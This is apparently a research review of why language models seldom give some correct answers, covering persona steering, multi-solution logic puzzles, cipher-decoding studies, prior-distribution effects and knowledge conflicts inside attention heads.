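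Persona effects carry over poorly between models, which makes any general rule about difficulty less useful. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how changing one attribute of a persona affected the log odds of an answer, using 57 attributes and seven pairs of models before and after post-training. In OLMo-3, supervised training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. The researchers also used the pattern of changes in one pair to predict the changes in another, adjusting only its overall strength. In 40 of 42 cases, this did worse than multiplying every attribute's effect by the same number. Rewording the prompt also made earlier measurements less useful.

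The language of the request can also affect how easily a prompt shifts a model's opinions. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) found that prompts readily shifted Gemma 3 27B's opinions in English, Romanian and Chinese, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 resisted such prompts in some languages but not others.

### Activations behind default and prompted personas

Liu et al. and Miehling et al. measured only what models wrote or answered. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered the activations of Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b towards 53 traits and had a model score each trait from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 by default and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait that starts below 70 is steerable if steering adds at least 10 points and intractable if steering fails.

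In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 steerable and one intractable. The largest gains came in traits such as exaggeration and flattery, which the models rarely show by default. This is partly a ceiling effect, since a trait that starts at 95 can gain only five points. Traits with low defaults are more informative because they all have room to rise. In gpt-oss-20b, 18 of these were steerable and five intractable, so a low default did not determine the outcome. The model refused to write the examples needed to build a steering vector for another trait, "evil", but a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked. These results concern activation steering, and a trait that resists it might still respond to a prompt.

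In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when a prompt gives it different preferences. They had Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks thousands of times and used the choices to score how much it favoured each task. They then trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's activations, to predict these scores. They trained the probe only on the default Assistant, with no persona prompt.

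The probe also worked for other personas. An evil persona's preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15), but the probe's predictions from the evil persona's activations correlated positively with that persona's preferences (0.24). The probe scored harmless tasks above harmful ones under the Assistant and below them under the evil persona. When the model chose between two tasks, adding the probe's direction to the activations for one and subtracting it from those for the other also shifted its choice. Across six personas, the chance of choosing a given task went from about 5 to 95 per cent between the extremes of steering.

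This fits the prompt-conditioned account. The prompt seems to change which tasks the model represents as desirable, while the model partly reuses the same representation of desirability. If the Assistant's preferences had stayed in place and only been overridden, the probe should still have scored harmless tasks higher. But Gilg and colleagues did not vary the strength of the persona prompts, so their results don't show whether preferences further from the default take more prompting.

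The same steering method had no comparable effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B. In that model, a probe trained on the Assistant also could not predict the preferences of a sadistic persona created by fine-tuning, so trained personas may not share the representation that prompted personas do.

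## Puzzles with several correct answers and one usual answer

Hou and Tang used puzzles whose correct solutions they could list in full. If a puzzle has six solutions and a model gives only two of them in 32 attempts, the researchers know which four are missing. They can then measure cued success for each missing solution by adding facts that rule out all the others. This lets them test whether the model has lost a solution or seldom chooses it, which is hard to do with opinions because nobody can list every opinion a model might voice.

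### A puzzle with two solutions

In one of the puzzles, Eric, Peter and Arnold live in a row of three houses. One is Danish, one British and one Swedish, and each loves a different sport out of basketball, tennis and soccer. There are four clues:

1. Eric lives in the second house.
2. The Dane lives somewhere to the right of Arnold.
3. The Briton lives somewhere to the right of the person who loves tennis.
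4. The Briton does not live in the third house.

Arnold has someone to his right, so he can't live in the third house. Eric lives in the second, so Arnold lives in the first and Peter in the third. The Briton has someone to his left and doesn't live in the third house, so he is Eric. Arnold loves tennis. The Dane lives to the right of Arnold, so Peter is the Dane and Arnold is the Swede. But the clues don't determine whether Eric or Peter loves soccer.

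Hou and Tang told the models that any arrangement satisfying the clues was acceptable. All six models usually answered that Peter loves soccer. When Hou and Tang added a clue that the basketball lover lives in the third house, only the other arrangement was possible, and the models gave that one.

Here the clue settles the only open choice, so the result shows little more than that the models can write the rarer arrangement. Other puzzles require more deduction. In one, five entities called E1 to E5 each take a different value from V1 to V5. The facts allow E1 to be V1 or V3, E2 V1 or V5, E3 V2 or V5, E4 only V4, and E5 V2 or V3. The clue that E1 is V3 forces E5 to be V2, which forces E3 to be V5 and then E2 to be V1. The model has to work through this chain to reach the cued solution.

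### Free and cued answers

Hou and Tang used 72 symbolic problems like the one with E1 to E5, 24 each with two, four or six solutions. They also made 48 variants of puzzles from ZebraLogic, a collection of logic grid puzzles, by removing clues until each had two to four solutions. They gave the puzzles to six open-weight models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered every puzzle 32 times without a cue and usually eight times for each cued solution.

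Every model had a clear default, meaning a solution it gave most often. On symbolic problems with two solutions, the default made up 78 to 88 per cent of valid answers in the four models tested first. An even choice would give about 57 per cent, because the more frequent of two equally likely answers usually makes up slightly more than half of a small sample. The models also tended to share defaults. Any two of them had the same one on 63 to 91 per cent of the symbolic problems, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance.

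The researchers ranked the symbolic solutions in the order in which a search that fills E1 first, then E2 and so on would reach them. In problems with six solutions, the last-ranked one, which was not always the rarest, appeared in only 4 to 10 per cent of free requests to the three models they studied most closely. But cued success was between 95 and 100 per cent at every rank. On ZebraLogic, cued success for the other solutions differed from that for the default by −3.6 to +1.9 percentage points across the six models.

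These results are strong evidence that the models had not lost the rarer solutions, but they only weakly test the competition account. A solution with a frequency of 4 per cent is not very rare, and a clue is a strong enough prompt to bring it close to 100 per cent even if competition matters. The clue also makes every competing answer wrong, so a model that checks its answers against the facts will reject them. In addition, the rarer solutions are ordinary text, unlike the answers in tasks where the correct text is itself improbable.

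Hou and Tang also changed a solution's frequency within one model, Olmo-3.1-32B, by leaving an earlier answer in the conversation and asking the same question again. That answer's share rose by 15 percentage points if it was the model's most probable answer and by 33 points if it was an alternative. The other solutions then had stronger competition, but the success rate for cueing them changed by less than one point. This is better evidence against the competition account than the comparison between solutions, because the puzzles and clues stayed the same. However, success was still near its ceiling, which limits this evidence too.

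The effect of training was less clear. In Olmo 3 7B Think, the default's share of valid answers rose from 64 to 70 per cent between supervised training and preference training, and cued success stayed above 99 per cent. But the two versions had different system prompts, and with the prompt held fixed, the estimated rise was only 1.7 points, which could be chance.

### How the layout of a puzzle sets the default

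Suppose Anna, Ben and Cara must each work a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Ben can't work Wednesday. Someone who fills the rota in order of names gives Anna Monday, Ben Tuesday and Cara Wednesday. Someone who starts with the person who has the fewest options gives Ben Monday, Anna Tuesday and Cara Wednesday. Both rotas are valid, and both people tried the days in order from Monday.

The models' defaults on symbolic problems mostly resembled the second rota. Hou and Tang call this pattern MRV-like, after the "minimum remaining values" rule that some constraint-solving programs use. They tested it on 48 new problems, each shown in four versions, and set the predictions before the models answered. Where the two search orders predicted different solutions, all six models' answers matched the fewest-candidates search more often than name order, by 26 to 45 percentage points. The fewest-candidates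 prediction was also the most common valid answer on 63 to 69 per cent of the 192 versions, while a random guess would have been on 21 per cent.

The exact rule is uncertain. In most of these problems, the entity with the fewest candidates also appears most often in the facts. When the researchers separated these two factors by restating some facts, four of the models' answers followed the number of candidates. When they used an "either/or" fact instead, only the two gpt-oss models' answers clearly did. A mixture of eight search procedures accounted for 52 to 80 per cent of the fitted distribution of answers in five models, and the remainder of each distribution resembled an even choice. The rule describes which answers the models give but does not establish that they search this way internally.

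Changing the order of a puzzle's listed values changed the default. The three-house puzzle listed the sports as basketball, tennis and soccer. A search that fills the houses from left to right gives Arnold tennis, then gives Eric basketball because it comes first in the list, and leaves soccer for Peter. That was the models' usual answer, and reversing the lists switched their replies to the other arrangement. Across the 48 ZebraLogic variants, reversing the lists raised the share of replies giving the solution predicted by the new order by 30 to 52 points. On the symbolic problems, an explicit instruction to search in a given order raised the share of replies giving the first solution found in that order by 39 to 91 points in five models.

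Reversing a list can make a rare solution common, even though the correct solutions and the reasoning needed to find one stay the same. The default frequency therefore depends on the layout, which fits the prompt-conditioned account. This also limits what anyone can conclude when a solution is rare under a single version of the prompt.

### Rare solutions without a clue

A clue that identifies one solution also makes the puzzle easier. For 197 of the 288 symbolic solutions, one added assignment was enough to rule out the puzzle's other solutions. The remaining 91, which include half of the solutions to the six-solution problems, needed two or three. With that much help, a model might reach a solution it could not find in the original puzzle.

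To check this, Hou and Tang asked four models for "a different solution" after their first answer. On the symbolic problems, the first two answers covered 56 to 61 per cent of the solutions on average. The highest possible average was 61 per cent, because some problems have only two solutions while others have as many as six. The models therefore almost always found a second solution without being given any new facts. On ZebraLogic, the two answers covered 60 to 75 per cent, out of a possible 78. This check is weaker for problems with six solutions, because the second answer may not have been the rarest one.

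The results were more mixed on three tasks from public planning benchmarks: choosing a meeting time, colouring a graph so that no neighbouring points share a colour, and planning a trip between cities. The table gives the cued success rate for the other solutions minus the rate for the default, in percentage points.

| Model | Meeting times | Graph colouring | Trip planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −3.6 | −6.4* | not tested |
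| Olmo-3.1-32B | −6.9* | −3.1 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | −9.4* | −1.3 | +2.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −9.1* | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | +0.1 | −0.7 | −8.0* |
| Gemma-4-26B | +0.1 | −0.5 | not tested |

An asterisk means that the researchers' test could not rule out a disadvantage of 10 points or more, not that the disadvantage was that large. Still, the default was easier to cue in 11 of the 15 comparisons, and the gap for gpt-oss-20b on meeting times is too large to be explained by chance. So default frequency may be weakly related to how hard an answer is to cue on these tasks. This could be because the usual answer competes with the other solutions, or because the others are harder to work out.

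Capability clearly mattered in trip planning. In a pilot, only 0.8 per cent of Qwen3-1.7B's itineraries and 3.9 per cent of Olmo-3.1-32B's were valid, so Hou and Tang left both models out. The near-equal cued success on this task therefore comes only from models that could already solve it reasonably often. Hou and Tang also left out Gemma, but because too many of its replies ran out of space.

The default also followed a different rule on each task. For meetings, five of the six models favoured the earliest possible time, although the researchers had removed the request for it. The sixth, Qwen3-1.7B, also had a strong default but chose the earliest time less often than chance.

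### Reordering compared with asking for randomness

A user may want to see the rarer solutions without knowing what they are. To compare methods for this, Hou and Tang measured breadth:

breadth = 1 / (B × Σ q²).

B is the number of solutions, q is the share of valid answers that give a particular solution, and the sum runs over all the solutions. If a model splits its answers evenly between two of four solutions, its breadth is 50 per cent. The table shows how much four methods changed breadth, in percentage points. Not every comparison included every model.

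| Method | Symbolic problems | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the presentation for each request | +28 to +43 | +13 to +31 |
| Put a random search order in the prompt | +26 to +49 | +11 to +44 |
| Ask for a random choice among the solutions | −3 to +2 | +1 to +5 |
| Raise the temperature by 0.25 | +2 to +7 | up to +9 |

Shuffling raised Qwen3-1.7B's breadth on six-solution problems from 41 to 77 per cent, equivalent to going from about 2.5 solutions to 4.6. The share of valid answers fell only from 98.4 to 97.0 per cent. Shuffling does not require a clue, but it does not steer the model towards any particular solution. Even if a model gave all six equally often, someone who wanted a specific one would need six requests on average.

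Shuffling the prompt did not help with meeting times, probably because the earliest time is the same in any arrangement. Listing the candidate times in random order did increase breadth, by 14 to 53 points, but in four of the six models it may have reduced the share of valid answers by more than the researchers' five-point limit.

Models are poor at choosing at random even when there is no puzzle to solve. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it answered 42 in 78 per cent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 per cent of calls. On some other tasks, the log odds of its most likely answer over the next most likely exceeded 14 (in natural logarithms). Lowering them to 0.85, the log odds of a 70/30 split, would take a temperature of about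 17, but the maximum allowed was 2.

Raising the temperature shifts probability towards unlikely words, including wrong ones. Suppose a model gives its usual answer a probability of 90 per cent and a rarer correct answer 1 per cent, and the other 9 per cent is spread evenly over 1,000 wrong answers. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales them all to sum to one. The usual answer falls to 9 per cent and the wrong answers together rise to 90 per cent, but the rarer correct answer stays at about 1 per cent.

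Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found that across 14 language models a few valid words took most of the probability, while other valid words were scattered among invalid ones in a long tail. They also studied a simplified case in which the valid words come first and probabilities fall geometrically from one word to the next. They proved that if almost every output must be valid, a sequence with m points of choice can have an effective coverage, as they measure it, of at most about 1/2<sup>m</sup> of the valid outputs. With five points of choice, that is about 3 per cent. In Hou and Tang's experiments, raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for Olmo-3.1-32B and 91 for gpt-oss-20b.

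**Verbalized Sampling.** This technique asks the model to write several answers with a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, designed it to counter a bias in preference training. They compared 6,874 pairs of replies that human raters had judged equally correct and found that the raters still preferred more typical text. If training follows such ratings perfectly, then among equally good answers

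new probability ∝ (old probability)<sup>γ</sup>, with γ = 1 + α/β.

Here α is how strongly the raters prefer typical text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, and an answer that was ten times rarer than another becomes a hundred times rarer. In this theory, an answer can become rare without the model getting worse at producing it.

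On creative writing, Verbalized Sampling gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of a direct request. When a preference-trained model wrote poems, it kept about 67 per cent of the base model's diversity with this technique and 24 per cent with a direct request. Asking for many answers may work as well. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of the answers to simple questions when asked to list up to 100, but 78 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

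The technique helped less on puzzles. Hou and Tang found that shuffling increased breadth by about 24 points more than Verbalized Sampling on the symbolic problems. On ZebraLogic, shuffling did better for two models, but the difference for the two gpt-oss models could be due to chance. The ZebraLogic comparison is also less reliable because the program that read the answers made more mistakes with Verbalized Sampling.

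Rewording a request can also reduce the share of the usual answer without adding many new answers. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5 per cent of the replies compared it to a river. The rest made many other comparisons, so the models could produce rarer ideas without special prompting. Across 12 topics, asking the model to write as a startling poet or to avoid the obvious metaphor reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable replies from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

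### Solutions missing from hundreds of samples

The most capable commercial models also have strong defaults, like the six public-weight models in Hou and Tang's study. In *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*, Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) compared 521 people with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on puzzles with three to eight solutions. They scored diversity from 0, for always giving the same solution, to 1, for giving every solution equally often. People averaged 0.82, GPT 0.29, Claude 0.48 and Gemini 0.45. Highlighting some cells or mirroring the puzzle changed which solutions the models chose, although the set of correct solutions stayed the same.

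Some correct solutions are much rarer than any that Hou and Tang cued. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) sampled 512 answers per problem from GPT-5.6 Sol. The Python problems had several hundred known solutions on average, but the samples contained only one to four of them. A solution that never appears in 512 samples probably makes up less than 0.6 per cent of the model's answers.

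Reinforcement learning may help explain this. It rewards all correct answers equally, but it can reinforce only the ones the model happens to produce during training. A solution that is slightly more common early on therefore gets more reinforcement and becomes more common still. After such training, the number of Python problems that Qwen2.5-3B solved in more than one way fell from 73 out of 128 to as few as 22. d'Aliberti and colleagues did not give the models clues to the missing solutions, so those solutions could be lost or just very rare. Giving such clues would extend Hou and Tang's test to much lower default frequencies, where the competition account predicts a larger effect.

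## Tasks whose correct answer is an improbable text

Rarity does predict difficulty on some tasks whose single correct answer is itself an unlikely string of words or letters. In Hou and Tang's puzzles, by contrast, the rarer solutions read as naturally as the usual ones.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which follow simple rules, such as decoding ciphers and sorting lists. They expected models trained to predict web text to do better at whatever is common in that text, even when the rules alone determine the answer. A journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. These models are several generations old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but their errors are still useful evidence about the rival accounts.

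### Common and rare versions of the same task

McCoy and colleagues compared seven pairs of tasks. In each pair, one task was common in web text and the other was rare but no more complicated. Models did better on the common task in all seven pairs, although some weaker models scored near zero on both. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on five of the pairs.

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
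|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 13: 51% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Translate into a play language | Pig Latin, with the ending "-ay": 39% | Invented variant, with the ending "-uv": 13% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters: 76% | From second letters: 3% |
| Calculate a linear function | 9x/5 + 32: 33% | 7x/5 + 31: 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

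A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Pig Latin moves a word's opening consonants to the end and adds "ay". The common linear function converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

GPT-4 decoded 82 per cent of messages enciphered with a shift of 1 and 76 per cent with a shift of 3, but only 2 per cent with a shift of 2. Complexity cannot explain these results, because moving letters back two places is surely no harder than moving them back three. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

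GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, and alphabetical order appears about 150 times as often in C4. For numbers, descending order appears only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4's sorting accuracy was nearly the same for both (80 and 82 per cent).

Accuracy does not always rise with frequency. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. Claude 3 also decoded some of the rare shifts well.

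*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found a similar pattern with counterfactual tasks, which change a familiar rule. For example, a model might have to say what a Python program would do if Python numbered list items from 1 instead of 0. Models did substantially worse on these versions, whether or not they wrote out their reasoning. GPT-4 usually passed a separate check that it understood the changed rule, so misreading the instructions does not explain most of its errors.

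### Decoding a message into an unlikely sentence

Suppose a message in a shift-13 cipher contains the word "punagrq". Moving each letter back 13 places, wrapping from a to z, gives "chanted". The cipher text for "changed" is "punatrq", which differs only in the fifth letter.

McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 an encoded sentence about names being chanted for security reasons. GPT-4 decoded it correctly except that it replaced "chanted" with "changed", which makes more sense there. The researchers made more sentences like this by taking plausible sentences and replacing one word with a similar but less plausible one. When decoding them, both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more plausible sentence more often than the correct one.

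A larger experiment used 100 sentences from a news site and two less probable versions of each. The first version replaced some words with unlikely but grammatical ones. The second also shuffled the words, so that the correct answer was close to nonsense. GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of the original sentences and 13 per cent of the shuffled ones, although the cipher was the same. The table shows its accuracy on this and four other tasks.

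| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift-13 cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse the order of the words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form an acronym | 76% | 67% |

For acronyms, the improbable answers are rare words rather than shuffled sentences. Improbable text in the question usually lowered accuracy less than improbable text in the answer. For example, when GPT-4 had to encode sentences with the cipher, its accuracy was 21 per cent for probable sentences and 11 per cent for improbable ones.

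### Task frequency, answer probability and default frequency

These experiments vary task frequency and answer probability, neither of which is a default frequency. Task frequency is how often a task appears in training text, which McCoy and colleagues estimated from public collections of web text. Answer probability is how likely the answer's words are as a piece of text, without the question. They estimated this with GPT-2, not with the models they were testing.

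A model presumably almost never decodes a cipher without being asked, whatever the shift, so the default frequency of decoding cannot explain why GPT-4 could decode a shift of 3 but not a shift of 2. Answer probability is closer to a default frequency, because it indicates which of two sentences a model would write more often without being asked. But a model would hardly ever write either sentence about the names by default, so the relevant measure is how much more probable one is than the other.

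Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, measured something closer to a default for ciphers. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no message, so every shift was equally plausible, but each model favoured some shifts over others, and the favoured shifts differed between models. Comparing each model's bias towards particular shifts with its accuracy at decoding them would test the competition account more directly than counts from web text do.

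### Less practice or a likelier rival

On the capability account, models fail at rare tasks because they have had little practice. On the competition account, a more probable string displaces the correct one. McCoy and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show how both could happen:

P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer).

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the cipher text. A perfect decoder would set it to zero for every wrong answer, so the second factor, the answer's prior probability, would make no difference. A model that decodes imperfectly gives some wrong answers a value above zero, and one with a high enough prior can then score higher than the correct answer.

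Suppose a model assigns "changed" 1,000 times the probability of "chanted" in the sentence about names. If it estimates that "chanted" fits the cipher text 100 times better, the odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the wrong word. With more practice, it might estimate that the fit is 10,000 times better, which would make the odds 10 to 1 in favour of the right word. Without the extra practice, the odds would also be 10 to 1 in favour of the right word if "changed" were only 10 times as probable as "chanted". An error can therefore depend on both practice and the word's probability, so the two explanations are compatible.

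The results for rare shifts fit the capability account well. With a shift of 10, GPT-4's answers were on average 68 single-letter edits away from the correct sentence, compared with about 3 for a shift of 13. GPT-4 had evidently not learned to decode a shift of 10. But its wrong answers were often famous quotations, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts such answers when the cipher text gives the model almost no information and the prior determines the output.

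The results for improbable sentences fit the competition account better, because the cipher stays the same and the errors tend towards more plausible text. Differences in how much practice the model has had could also play a part, since it has probably seen common words in cipher more often than rare ones.

Pig Latin speakers disagree about what to add to words that begin with a vowel. GPT-4's accuracy at writing the different variants ranged from 23 to 42 per cent, roughly in line with how common they are. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated Pig Latin back into English, the variant made no significant difference to accuracy. A model has to write the unfamiliar ending when translating into Pig Latin, but only has to remove it when translating back. An unfamiliar rule may therefore be more of a problem when the answer itself has to look unfamiliar.

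Rare words lower a model's accuracy only slightly when the alternative answer is equally rare. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) paired nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured how often a model gave the grammatical one the higher probability. Replacing common words with very rare ones made the sentences much less probable, but reduced the accuracy of seven base models by only 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. Both sentences in a pair contained rare words, so neither had much of an advantage.

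Accuracy fell further when the correct answer depended on the properties of a particular word. One test of passive sentences relied on the fact that one can readjust something but cannot flounce it. Accuracy on this test fell by 14 points on average, which fits the capability account, because models get less training on rare verbs. Human judges also did worse on these kinds of sentences when the words were very rare, so part of the drop may come from ambiguous test items.

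### Testing whether the model already has the answer

If a model gets an answer wrong because another string is more probable, reducing the influence of the prior should correct the answer without teaching the model anything new. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tried this with the assistant version of Llama 3 8B in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution in Large Language Models*. In one example, Llama had to decode "jogjefm", a cipher text with a shift of 1. It listed the letters i, n, f, i, d, e and l correctly, but then answered "infield" instead of "infidel".

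They used three tasks on which the model favoured common answers: counting repeated letters, decoding a shift cipher and forming acronyms. In the counting task, Llama did well when the correct number was a multiple of ten and scored zero for most other numbers. They then tried two remedies. One was an instruction not to rely on prior knowledge. The other was light fine-tuning, which trained a small set of added weights on 2,000 to 8,000 examples. None of the test answers appeared in the training examples, so the model could not succeed by memorising them.

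| Method | Counting | Shift cipher | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| Added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 37.5% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning the best single layer | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The instruction is the cleaner test of competition because it contains no information about how to count or form acronyms. It roughly quadrupled accuracy on both of those tasks but barely helped with the cipher, so either the instruction was too weak or something other than the prior caused most of the cipher errors.

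After fine-tuning, counting errors no longer followed the prior. The peaks at multiples of ten disappeared, and the model made more mistakes on longer strings, as expected if length were the main difficulty. Fine-tuning also helped less with multiplying three-digit numbers and writing out a letter a given number of times, two tasks where no obvious common answer competes with the correct one. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model's internal representations already contained the information needed for the correct answers.

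They also looked for the prior inside the model. To find out which words the model ranked highly in advance, they had it predict the answer before giving it the cipher text. They then read each layer's activations as if they were the model's final output, and compared the resulting ranking of words with the ranking from the earlier predictions. In most layers, the two rankings were significantly correlated either for nearly all questions or for almost none, so the prior seems to affect some layers much more than others.

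The evidence that the answers were already in the model is indirect. Training on thousands of examples, repeated 50 times, could have taught the model a better procedure as well as weakening the prior. Multiplication also differs from counting in other ways besides lacking a common answer. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to read the answers from the activations, it failed on answers it had not seen in training. Two kinds of activation steering did not help much either, reaching only 4 and 7 per cent accuracy on acronyms.

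Even so, the results for counting and acronyms are hard to explain by a lack of ability alone, because a single sentence made the model much better at tasks it had seemed nearly unable to do.

### Worked examples and written-out steps

With personas, 128 examples were enough to change a model's answers almost completely, but examples can be much less useful for ciphers. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o 50 worked examples of shifts of 6, 9 and 12, which together covered every letter of the alphabet. When the model had to answer immediately, the examples hardly improved its accuracy. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports larger gains from examples on simple ciphers, but little or no gain on complex ones.

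Letting GPT-4o write out its steps helped more. Musawi and Lu had it encode and decode English words with a shift of 9, and its overall accuracy was 4 per cent when it could give only the answer and 34 per cent when it could reply freely. They also asked it to write a Python function along with its answer. Every function gave the correct result when they ran it, even where the model's own answer was wrong. So GPT-4o could state the procedure reliably but often failed to carry it out, which is closer to the capability account.

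When GPT-4o could write out its steps, unfamiliar shifts lowered its accuracy on English words but not on nonsense words. It decoded English words with 100 per cent accuracy for the familiar shift of 3, 80 per cent for 6 and 68 per cent for 9. With nonsense words, the figures were 28, 40 and 32 per cent. The improbable answers made the task much harder at every shift. Each figure comes from only 25 texts, so the differences among the three nonsense-word figures could easily be chance.

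### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long series of steps before they answer, which should help them apply a rule to unfamiliar text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their experiments with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It decoded 92 per cent of the most probable sentences and 47 per cent of the least probable. It did much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was.

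The effect of task frequency was smaller. At first, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of the tasks, but many of its scores were near 100 per cent. When McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", sorting into alphabetical order became clearly easier than sorting into reverse alphabetical order. A shift of 13 also became easier than a shift of 12 when the answers were less probable.

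Accuracy alone can miss a difference in difficulty, because o1-preview sometimes used more reasoning tokens on the rare version of a task while scoring almost the same. On acronyms, it scored 100 per cent with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, the rare version, but used far more tokens for the second letters. On three of the five kinds of task, however, the common and rare versions took almost the same number of tokens.

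Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) compare more models in *CipherBank*. They tested 262 passages in several ciphers, each time giving the model three examples and leaving it to work out the rule. The ciphers included the shift of 13 and Atbash, which swaps a with z, b with y and so on. Atbash is probably the rarer of the two in training text. The table gives the share of passages each model decoded exactly, for six of the models tested.

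| Model | Shift of 13 | Atbash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 55% | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 73% | 59% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 46% | 68% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 60% | 79% |

Atbash, the rarer cipher, was much harder than the common shift cipher for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but easier for both o1 models. Perhaps a model that can reason at length can work out a reversed alphabet from examples more easily than the size of a shift. Other factors matter too, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet did nearly as well on Atbash without reasoning training, and DeepSeek-R1 still did better on the common cipher.

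The prior can also interfere during long reasoning. Musawi and Lu found that when the correct answer was nonsense, QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often expressed doubt about its decoded text and ran out of space before giving a final answer. In a single test, DeepSeek-R1 expressed similar doubts but eventually gave the right answer. When they asked it to encode the same nonsense words with the cipher, it made small spelling errors in all five attempts.

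All of these reasoning models date from 2024 or early 2025. Current models are much stronger and may make too few mistakes on short ciphers to reveal differences in accuracy. A new test would need to use longer or stranger messages, or count reasoning tokens, as McCoy and colleagues did with o1-preview.

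## Facts in the prompt that contradict facts learned in training

Suppose a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital is. A model that learned the right answer in training can reply "Warsaw", or it can repeat "London" from the prompt. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Writing either name takes no skill, so capability should hardly matter. Because each answer is a single name, researchers can also follow its score through the network. In these conflicts, they have looked inside the model for competition between the default and the prompted answer, which was only a possible explanation for the results in most of the earlier experiments.

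### Frequent and rare facts

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) paired 248 countries with the capitals of other countries to make 62,992 prompts. They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models, and measured frequency by counting how often each country and city appeared in Pythia's public training text.

The more often a country appeared, the more often the models kept its learned capital despite the prompt. Larger models kept the learned capital more often, and as model size increased, this tendency appeared first for the most frequent countries. Both findings fit the competition account if a country's frequency reflects how strongly the model favours the learned answer.

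Models were less likely to repeat a false city when it was common, such as Beijing, than when it was rare, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. If common words were simply easier to elicit, the result should have been the opposite. Perhaps the models had linked Beijing so firmly to China that a sentence linking it to Poland had little effect. If so, the relevant default frequency is how often a model gives "Beijing" as the capital of Poland, and its overall frequency of writing "Beijing" is a poor substitute.

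### Turning one attention head up or down

Self-attention in each layer is done by several attention heads working in parallel. Pythia-1.4b has 24 layers with 16 heads each, for a total of 384. Each head takes its own weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, multiplies it by a matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that all the layers share.

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score for every word. Because the stream is a sum, researchers can convert one head's contribution into scores separately. Suppose a head adds 3 to the score of "Warsaw" and 1 to the score of "London". The difference between two words' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds between them, so this head adds 2 to the log odds of "Warsaw" over "London". (This leaves out a rescaling step before the final scores.)

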